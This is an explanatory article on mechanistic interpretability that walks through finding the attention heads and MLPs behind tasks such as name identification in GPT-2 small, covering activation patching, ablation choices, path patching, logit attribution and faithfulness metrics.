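# Reverse engineering language models: finding the attention heads and MLPs behind a task

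## Transformers, components and the idea of a circuit

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets its millions or billions of parameters, and nobody writes down what they do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides it into steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal.

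One branch of the field studies the parts defined by a model's architecture. In a GPT-style language model, these are mostly attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which are called components. Researchers choose a narrow behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name, search for the few components that produce it, and try to state what each one does.

### One prompt through GPT-2 small

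Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is far weaker than current models but shares their basic design. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, it has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers, and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each layer also has one MLP, so the model has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, or 156 components in all.

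The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is much studied and comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). An English speaker expects the next word to be "Mary", which counts as the correct answer.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens because "empowers" splits into "em" and "powers". The prompt about Mary and John contains only common words, so each of its thirteen words is one token, and the comma brings the total to fourteen. The model then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token, called its embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

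These fourteen vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. In each layer, the twelve heads read the stream in parallel and add their outputs to it. The layer's MLP then reads the updated stream and adds its own output. No component overwrites the stream, so a later component can cancel something already in it only by adding its negative.

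After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If " Mary" has the highest logit, it is the model's top prediction.

### What a head does and what an MLP does

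At the start, the vector at the final "to" encodes only that word and its position. Information about names such as Mary has to come from earlier positions, and only attention heads move information between positions.

A head's operation has two parts. One determines where the head looks. For a given position i, the head computes a score for every position j up to and including i, and a mask rules out later positions. Textbooks describe this with "queries" and "keys", but Elhage and colleagues multiply the two underlying matrices into a single QK matrix. Apart from a fixed scaling, the score is then

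sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · W_QK xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. A softmax over the scores gives weights aᵢⱼ that sum to one, the head's attention pattern. To "attend" to a token means nothing more than to give it a large weight.

The other part determines what the head copies. The OV matrix transforms the vector at each source position, and the head adds the weighted sum to the stream at position i:

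output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

In GPT-2 small, each attention head compresses the information it moves into 64 numbers, so it carries only a small part of what the residual stream holds at the source position.

The split lets researchers study the two matrices separately and predict some of a model's errors from the form of the equations. In a small one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raised the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current word is "in" or "at", such a head attends back to "keep", and its OV matrix raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The OV matrix acts only on "keep", regardless of whether the current word is "in" or "at", so the same head also wrongly raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

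For the prompt about Mary and John, a head could have a QK matrix that gives high scores to names when the current token is "to", and an OV matrix that turns a name's vector into an output that raises that name's logit. This head would copy names from earlier in the sentence into the prediction. It would not solve the problem alone, since it would copy "John" as readily as "Mary". Some other component would have to steer its attention away from the repeated name.

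An MLP processes each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a function that pushes negative values towards zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 intermediate units is a neuron. One can think of a neuron as detecting some pattern in the stream and adding a fixed vector in proportion to the pattern's strength. An MLP can thus combine information that heads have brought to a position with what was already there.

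MLPs are harder to analyse than attention heads because of the nonlinear function in the middle. Once its attention pattern is fixed, a head is a linear map, so one can multiply its matrices together and inspect the result. This method doesn't work for an MLP. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of the models they analysed and called this a major weakness of their work, since MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

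### Contributions, edges and circuits

To find which components matter, researchers need a task, which in this literature means a behaviour defined by a set of prompts, the expected answers and a score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that a task such as "addition" has no formal specification beyond the dataset that represents it. For the name task, Wang and colleagues wrote fifteen sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, so strictly speaking their findings are about those sentences.

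The usual score is the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right answer minus its logit for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The subtraction also isolates the choice between the two names, because a component that makes every name more likely raises both logits equally and leaves the difference unchanged.

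The additive design of the stream now pays off. The final vector at the last position is a plain sum of the embedding e, the 144 head outputs and the 12 MLP outputs, small constant terms aside:

x = e + h₁ + … + h₁₄₄ + m₁ + … + m₁₂

Let d be the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John". The logit difference is the dot product of d with x, up to a rescaling, and a dot product distributes over a sum:

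logit difference ≈ d·e + d·h₁ + … + d·h₁₄₄ + d·m₁ + … + d·m₁₂

Each term is one component's own contribution to the answer. A component with a large positive term pushes the model towards "Mary", and one with a negative term pushes it towards "John".

The model normalises the final vector before it computes the logits, and the size of this rescaling depends on the whole sum, so the terms add up exactly only if one holds the scale fixed. Wang and colleagues tried several approximations and got similar results with each, which suggests that this problem is minor. A more serious problem is that a component may have no direct effect on the logits and still be indispensable, because a later component reads its output. The sum does not capture this indirect effect. To detect it, researchers have to intervene on the running model, by ablation (replacing a component's output) or by activation patching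 (copying in an output from another run).

Every component reads a stream that contains the outputs of all earlier components, so any earlier component can affect any later one, however many layers lie between them. Each edge in the graph represents a connection through which one component's output reaches a later component. With the embedding as the starting point and the logits as the end point, GPT-2 small has 11,611 edges. An earlier output can change a head's queries, its keys or the values it copies, and researchers who count these routes separately get 32,491.

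Many of these edges may carry almost no information. A head in GPT-2 small writes into at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and a later head reads from at most 64. If the two sets of dimensions do not overlap, the heads do not interact, even though the architecture allows it.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and sometimes of the connections between them, proposed as responsible for a task. Rai and colleagues write the model as a graph G = (N, E) of nodes and edges, and a circuit as a subgraph C = (N_C, E_C). They count the circuit as a faithful explanation if ablating everything outside C preserves the model's behaviour on the task.

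### From features to components

The word "circuit" originally referred to a finer structure than a set of attention heads and MLPs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The nodes of their circuits were features, and the edges were the weights between them. A feature is a direction in a layer, often a single neuron, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In one circuit, a neuron detected cars by combining features for wheels at the bottom of its receptive field with features for windows at the top.

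In the next layer, however, they found no dedicated car neuron. The network spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly responded to dogs. They called this superposition, which means that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so features share units. This is possible because an n-dimensional space has only n perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can tell them apart. But superposition makes the network harder for researchers to interpret, because neurons can have several unrelated meanings. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, researchers have to disentangle 25 possible connections behind a single weight.

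There are strong reasons to expect individual neurons in language models to be hard to interpret. By the middle of GPT-2 small, six MLPs with a total of 18,432 neurons have written into a stream of only 768 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had little success in interpreting neurons in such models, but found attention heads more tractable. In two-layer models they identified induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, and this encouraged others to treat heads as the units of analysis. Wang and colleagues did so a year later and described their definition of a circuit as "more coarse-grained" than that of Olah's group.

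Heads and MLPs are coarser units than neurons, which keeps the search manageable. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLPs, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. Convenience is a weak reason to choose a unit, though. Sharkey and colleagues warn that heads, like neurons, can respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may span more than one layer. Other researchers have gone back to smaller units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled a model's subject-verb agreement with about a hundred neurons.

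### The working hypothesis

Research on components rests on the hypothesis that, for a given task, a small share of the model's components is responsible for most of its performance, and that a person can describe the role of each of these components. In practice, the hypothesis also includes a third claim, that the same components are responsible on every example. Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false.

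The claim about number is the easiest to test, though "small" and "most" are both matters of convention. Automated methods typically add edges until the circuit recovers at least 80 per cent of the model's score, then report its size. That size depends on what one counts. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 heads, which is 18 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small, but only 1.1 per cent if one counts each head separately at each token position. Both figures exclude the MLPs, which were all left running. Circuits in larger models have more heads. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives circuits of 107 and 111 heads for two models of about three billion parameters, on the task of labelling a sentence after seeing labelled examples. Each circuit reproduces the behaviour, but has too many heads for a person to keep in mind without sorting them into groups.

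Sorting the components requires the claim about roles, which rests on a different kind of evidence. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* groups twelve heads, which a late search added for one of the models, by attention pattern: four attend to the labels of the examples, seven attend to the sentence awaiting a label, and one is a "sink", a head that attends to a default token. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but finding out what the head copies from them takes an analysis of the OV matrix or further experiments. Superposition is a particular threat to the claim about roles. Even if a circuit has very few components, each might do several unrelated jobs, and then no short description of any one of them would be accurate.

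Researchers have mostly assumed, without testing it, that most of the same units recur across individual examples of a task. Rai and colleagues call this an "unstated hypothesis" of the standard procedure, which scores every edge on every prompt, averages the scores and returns one circuit. Li and Subramani treat it as a separate property to measure, which they call consistency. Average scores cannot show whether the same units recur, because a component that matters a little on every prompt can have the same mean score as one that matters a great deal on a tenth of them.

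## Measuring what a component contributes

The idea of testing a component by changing its output comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this method to language models, treating heads and neurons as intermediate steps, like the aspirin, between a model's input and its output.

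In a study of gender bias, researchers gave a model the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio of "he" to "she" rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one component, they left "nurse" in the prompt but gave the component the value it takes when the word is "man". In a related experiment on GPT-2 small, changing the attention patterns of ten heads had as large an effect as changing those of all 144.

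### A patching experiment, step by step

Activation patching applies the same idea to any task with paired prompts. For example, the clean prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the corrupted prompt "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The two have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

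The researcher runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts and stores the output of every component. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt again, replacing one component's output with its stored output from the corrupted run. Later heads and MLPs run as usual, so the change can spread to them. The researcher records the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", repeats the procedure for every other component, and averages each component's results over many pairs of prompts.

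Suppose the clean logit difference is 4.0. The corrupted prompt mentions neither Mary nor John, so its logit difference is about 0.0. With one head patched, the clean prompt gives 1.0. The normalised effect is

effect lost = (LD_clean − LD_patched) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted) = (4.0 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 0.0) = 0.75

so replacing this head's output removes 75 per cent of the effect. Some papers give the complement instead. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the share of the gap that separates the patched run from the corrupted one, here 0.25. The scores of different components need not add up to 100 per cent, and some are negative. If patching a head raised the logit difference from 4.0 to 5.0, the effect lost would be −25 per cent, which means that the head normally works against the right answer.

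The score also depends on the corrupted prompt. Changing "John gave" to "Mary gave" makes "John" the right answer and lowers the logit difference to about −4.0. A drop of 3.0 is then only 37.5 per cent of the gap.

Patching can detect a component only if its output differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation finds components that track the language. Neither finds a component that responds only to the fact that the sentence is about a location, because that is true of all three prompts. The choice of prompts has also affected which components researchers find in practice. GPT-2 small has three main heads that copy the right name into the prediction. Zhang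 and Nanda found at most one of them when they corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of their method found all three when they corrupted the two names in the first clause.

### What to put in the component's place

Swapping in an output from another prompt is one kind of ablation. A simpler kind, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero. This removes everything the component would have added to the residual stream, including whatever it adds on every prompt, which later components may rely on. For example, a head might always write a value between 9 and 11 in some direction, and a later neuron might respond when the value exceeds 10. Zeroing the head's output gives the neuron a value far outside anything that occurred in training, rather than just removing information, and nothing in training shaped how the model responds to that value. Wang and colleagues, who found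 the name circuit in GPT-2 small, got noisy results from zero ablation and abandoned it for this reason.

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps only the information that is constant across the set, so the result depends on which prompts are in it. In the name task, every sentence repeats a name. An average over those sentences would still carry the information that some name is repeated, which helps the model answer. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, and did so separately for each template so that each position kept its grammatical role. The mean can still be a value the component never produces, such as 0 for a head that writes +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half.

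Resampling ablation avoids this problem by replacing the component's output with its real output on another prompt. When that prompt is the corrupted partner of the clean one, resampling ablation is the same operation as the patching experiment above. But the replacement output carries information about the prompt it came from. For example, a patched head might add information about "Alice" to a residual stream where every other component has added information about Mary and John.

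Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the actual prompt. Only deletion shows how much the model needs the component. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

M(X) is the full model's prediction on a prompt X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant a, because the expected damage from a randomly drawn replacement is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than the best one. Any damage beyond this minimum must therefore come from spoofing.

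On the name task, for the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resampling and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured was therefore a side effect of the replacement value. The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from paired prompts, and the rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation. The drawbacks of optimal ablation are that it requires fitting a constant for every component, and that this constant, like a mean, may be a value the component never produces.

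Researchers still disagree about which replacement to use. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend paired prompts in most situations, because these can vary a single property and hold the rest fixed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) argues for mean ablation, on the ground that it yields much more complete circuits than patching. This is plausible, since a paired prompt leaves in place everything the two prompts share. The choice can determine whether a circuit appears to work. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for completing Python documentation worked when the outputs of all other connections came from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits, from different models, had an accuracy of 0.00, while a third still had 0.92. Li and Subramani sensibly repeated their main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

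### Unnatural states

Another way to corrupt a prompt, without writing a second one, is to add random noise to the embeddings of its key words. Zhang and Nanda found evidence that this disrupts more than the information being studied. On clean prompts, the three name-copying heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the names reversed their roles but kept this pattern, whereas noise left the heads attending to both names about equally, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. This disruption distorted the patching results. Restoring four earlier heads that steer this attention recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only 49 per cent of it after noise.

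Even natural outputs can combine into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the circle, but taking the first coordinate of one and the second of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, 1.41r from its centre. The paper also shows that several common interventions produce such states in real models. This is often harmless because later layers ignore the difference, but the unnatural state can also activate a pathway that ordinary prompts never use, so that the model gives the expected answer for the wrong reason.

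Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, so that they knew which interventions depended on them. On a task about gendered pronouns, two standard measures of how far an altered state lies from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying these interventions. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons operating outside their usual range. The figure reached about 30 per cent in one setting with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, but there an optimiser had searched for effective directions after the experimenters had ruled out the genuine one. Ordinary patching involves no such search, so the low figure is the more relevant one. It isn't conclusive, because the check can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is abnormal.

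### Noising and denoising

The experiment with Mary and John used noising, which puts a corrupted output into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean output into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two methods can give opposite results for the same component.

Two toy models show why. Each has two heads, A and B, whose outputs a and b are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. In the first model, either head is enough, because a later MLP sets the logit difference to 4 × max(a, b). In the second, the logit difference is 4 × min(a, b), so both heads are needed. The table also includes a third model for comparison, in which the two heads' effects add up.

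| Logit difference | Clean | Corrupted | Noise A only | Denoise A only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices: 4 × max(a, b) | 4 | 0 | 4 (nothing lost) | 4 (all restored) |
| Both needed: 4 × min(a, b) | 4 | 0 | 0 (all lost) | 0 (nothing restored) |
| Additive: 2a + 2b | 4 | 0 | 2 (half lost) | 2 (half restored) |

In the either-or model, noising one head has no effect because the other is still clean, so a researcher who noises one head at a time concludes that neither matters. Denoising them one at a time shows that both do. In the both-needed model, denoising one head has no effect because the other is still corrupted, but noising them one at a time shows that both matter. The two methods give the same result only in the additive model.

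*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to whole circuits built from these three kinds of gate. It points out that most automatic search methods rely on noising, so they cannot fully recover either-or structures. Real models contain such structures. For example, some heads take over when a researcher ablates another, which is a form of self-repair. Noising A and B together would expose the redundancy, but GPT-2 small has 12,090 pairs of components to test, and some redundant groups may have more than two members.

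The toy models also show that the effect of head A depends on which other components are on. In the either-or model, switching A off lowers the model's output by 4 when B is off and has no effect when B is on. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that patching scores in general contain such interaction effects. These effects grow with the distance between the clean and the patched output and are negligible only where the model responds almost linearly between the two.

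Denoising can miss components in earlier layers. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising finds both the head and the neuron, but denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already includes the head's contribution. In the extreme case, restoring the entire residual stream at the last layer always restores the answer, which doesn't show how the model computed it. Successful denoising therefore identifies a cross-section of the circuit that all the relevant information passes through, not the full circuit.

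A failed patch doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant either. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context around it, and recommends adding ablations, fresh prompts and control patches. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two control patches. The main patch copies head outputs from a prompt that follows the same rule as the target. One control copies from a prompt with the same rule but unrelated tokens, and the other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit. The result counts as evidence for the circuit only if the main patch restores more than either control.

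### Path patching

Patching a head shows its total effect, by every route. If head A matters, it may write to the logits itself, or it may change what a later head B attends to, or both. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, isolates one connection. To measure how a sender, head A, directly affects a receiver, head B, it takes four runs:

1. Run the corrupted prompt and store all outputs.
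2. Run the clean prompt and store all outputs.
3. Run the clean prompt with A's output from the corrupted run, and hold every other head at its clean output. Store the input that B would now receive.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, give B the stored input, let everything else run normally, and record the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run stops A from affecting B through another head. The MLPs still respond to the change, so a "direct" effect in this version can pass through MLPs but not through other heads. The receiver can be a head's queries, keys or values, or the final residual stream, in which case the experiment measures A's direct effect on the logits. Wang and colleagues started with the final residual stream, found the few heads that write the answer, then used those heads as the next receivers and continued backwards through the model.

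Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its output is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network, and one can label the copies separately:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

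We can test whether the second layer uses the output of the first by feeding the corrupted input to x₃ and the clean input to the other three. If G doesn't change, that path is unimportant on these prompts.

Researchers used this method to correct a plausible account of two induction heads (heads that continue repeated text) in a small two-layer model. In the simplest account, these heads copy information that depends only on the token they attend to, before any layer has processed it. Keeping just that path for the copied values explained 64.1 per cent of the heads' effect on the model's predictions. Adding the paths on which first-layer heads process the same token raised this to 86.2 per cent. Researchers could not have obtained these figures from attention patterns alone.

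Path patching takes a lot of compute because even GPT-2 small has thousands of edges, so researchers often use gradient approximations for larger models. *The Same But Different* (2024) also points out that path patching on its own identifies important heads, but not what they do.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution, the measure that needs the least compute, requires no intervention. Each component's score is its own term in the sum that makes up the logit difference, so a single run scores every component.

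These scores measure something slightly different from path patching. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference on every prompt has an attribution of 1, but patching it changes nothing, because its output is the same in both runs. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the indirect effects that attribution leaves out. It swaps a component's clean output into the corrupted run just before the final normalisation, when no later component can read it. The resulting change is the direct effect, and subtracting it from the total effect of an ordinary patch gives the indirect effect.

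Attribution can mislead even about direct effects. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes a four-layer model in which later components erase what an early head has written, apparently to free up space in the residual stream. If the early head writes +2 in the direction of "Mary", the right answer, and a later head writes −2 to remove it, attribution shows two strong, opposite effects, although together the heads contribute nothing. Ablating the early head would reveal this, because the later head would have nothing to erase and the logit difference would stay the same.

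### How the score changes the ranking

All these experiments need a number to describe the change in the output, and different numbers pick out different components. The main alternatives to the logit difference are the probability of the right answer and the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the change:

KL = Σₜ P_clean(t) · log( P_clean(t) / P_patched(t) )

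where the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary.

Probability is the easiest measure to understand but the riskiest to use, because components add to logits and the softmax turns equal additions into very unequal changes in probability. In a choice between two names, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the probability of the right name from 27 to 73 per cent, while raising it from 4 to 6 raises the probability only from 98.2 to 99.8 per cent. A component can therefore look decisive just because it pushes the probability of the right name past 50 per cent.

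Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in GPT-2 small, which has two heads that lower the logit of the right name. They denoised each head in turn and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. In the corrupted runs, the original right name had a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that, and the threshold for detection was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was not detected. With a stronger corruption, which cut the starting probability to 0.0005, neither head was detected. When they measured logit difference instead, they detected both heads in each experiment.

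But the logit difference can also mislead in denoising. A corrupted prompt often makes the model predict the wrong name with high confidence. A patch that only damages the model makes all its predictions less confident, which lowers the wrong name's logit and so raises the difference, as if the patch had restored the right answer. Looking at the two logits separately shows which of them moved. The logit difference also misses components that raise both names equally, which is a drawback if the question is how the model predicts that a name should come next.

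KL divergence measures any change from the original output, whether it helps or hurts the right answer, so it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

With any metric, researchers must also decide whether to average the changes themselves or their absolute sizes. If a patch raises the logit difference by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average change is zero, but the average size of the change is 2. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that this cancellation is sometimes useful, because with balanced prompts it removes irrelevant influences such as a general preference for common words. However, it can also make a component that affects every answer appear to have no effect.

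## Testing whether a small set of components explains a task

Patching and ablation score components one at a time. A circuit is a set of components proposed to explain a task together, so researchers also test them together. They ablate everything outside the circuit, leave the circuit running on the clean prompt, and check how well the model still performs the task.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's score. Let m(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, m(C) the average with only circuit C intact, and m(∅) the average with every component ablated. Rai and colleagues follow earlier work in computing

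faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and ablating everything lowers it to 0.4. A circuit that reaches 3.1 has a faithfulness of (3.1 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 0.75. Now suppose some heads reduce the logit difference, and a second circuit leaves them out. Its logit difference might be 4.9, which gives a faithfulness of 4.5 / 3.6 = 1.25. The second circuit performs the task better than the model does, but it is no better than the first circuit as an account of the model, because both scores are 0.25 away from 1. A negative score means the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

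### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still omit half of the mechanism. In the either-or toy model, head A or head B alone is enough. A circuit that contains only A has a logit difference of 4, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is 1. But the circuit can't explain why the full model would perform just as well without A, because it omits B.

Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to detect such omissions. A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike when one removes the same parts from both. Let F be the average logit difference, K any subset of the circuit, and C \ K the circuit without K. Then

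incompleteness(K) = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small for every K. If K is head A, the one-head circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has head B and scores 4. The incompleteness is 4, as large as the model's entire logit difference. A circuit with both heads has an incompleteness of 0 for every K.

Minimality means that every part of the circuit makes a difference to the task. A test that removed one head at a time would reject both heads of the two-head circuit, since each covers for the other. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues remove other parts of the circuit first. For each component v, they look for a set K of other components that makes this score large:

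minimality(v, K) = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

For head A, the right choice of K is head B. With B already removed, removing A lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit. Removing a third head that the model never used would leave the logit difference unchanged, whatever the choice of K.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test one by one, so the result depends on which subsets researchers try. The name circuit in GPT-2 small is 87 per cent faithful, and it looked complete when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But when they used a greedy search to look for bad cases, they found subsets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09. The full model's logit difference is 3.56, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit omits. The subsets from the greedy search mostly mixed heads with different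 roles, which makes it hard to tell what is missing.

### How the ablation method changes the score

These formulas leave open how to ablate the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that researchers have to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate components, edges or entire paths
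- what value to put in their place
- at which token positions to do so
- whether to destroy clean information or restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

The seven earlier papers they compared used seven different combinations.

They then retested the name circuit under several of these combinations. The original score of 87 per cent came from mean-ablating the heads outside the circuit. Other reasonable choices gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating edges gave higher scores than ablating whole heads. The version that best matched the published hypothesis, with specific edges at specific token positions, had a median score well over 100 per cent.

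The score also depends on the order of averaging and division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging the ratios gives a much higher score, because the full model's logit difference is close to zero on some prompts. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.0, the ratio is 10,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues found a few prompts with ratios in the tens of thousands of per cent. Dividing by small numbers partly explains these outliers, but the scores also varied widely among ordinary prompts.

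The baseline m(∅) can also change with the ablation method. When a model had to recall which of three sports an athlete plays, mean-ablating the whole model left it with about 33 per cent accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. Resampling lowered accuracy to zero, because the replacement outputs came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport and encoded that wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues argue that these methods can find different circuits without any of them being mistaken. Their example is a model built by Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the algorithm is known in advance. The program calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge in the model carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same on every prompt. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the edge appears unnecessary, but zero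 ablation destroys it, so the edge appears essential. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of positions counts as part of the task.

Miller and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers describe their ablation method exactly and decide which task they expect the circuit to perform. In the name task, researchers can use mean ablation to study how the model chooses between two names, or zero ablation to also study why it predicts a name at all. If a hypothesis specifies edges or token positions, the test should ablate at that level. These points don't show that Wang and colleagues found the wrong heads, but readers need to know the ablation method to interpret a score of 87 per cent.

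### Comparing circuits with the model and with chance

A faithfulness score also needs a reference point, since a random circuit of the same size might do nearly as well. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from Tracr models. The other four came from trained models, and their tasks are continuing repeated text, choosing the right name, completing a range of years such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19", and filling in the next argument in a Python function's documentation.

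Three of the tests are strict. In the equivalence test, the circuit should outperform the full model on about half of the prompts, as it would if the two differed only by chance. In the independence test, Shi and colleagues ablate the circuit and check whether the remaining model's scores are statistically unrelated to the full model's. In the minimality test, they remove each edge of the circuit in turn and compare the effect with that of removing an irrelevant edge, taken from a random path they add to the circuit.

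| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit beats the model) | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass (identical by design) | Pass | Pass |
| Repeated text | Fail (3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Names | Fail (24%) | Fail | Fail |
| Years | Fail (7%) | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail (10%) | Fail | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the main results list the Python circuit as minimal, but the appendix reports that more than half of its edges are no more important than irrelevant ones.

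Some of these failures are less serious than they look. The equivalence test measures how often the circuit does worse than the model, but not by how much, so a circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail. The minimality test removes one edge at a time from an otherwise intact circuit, so it would reject both heads of the either-or toy model. A pass can also be weak evidence, because Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

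There is better evidence that the circuits for names and years are too large. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the names circuit and about half from the years circuit with little effect on faithfulness. However, some of those edges may be backups, which a complete circuit would need.

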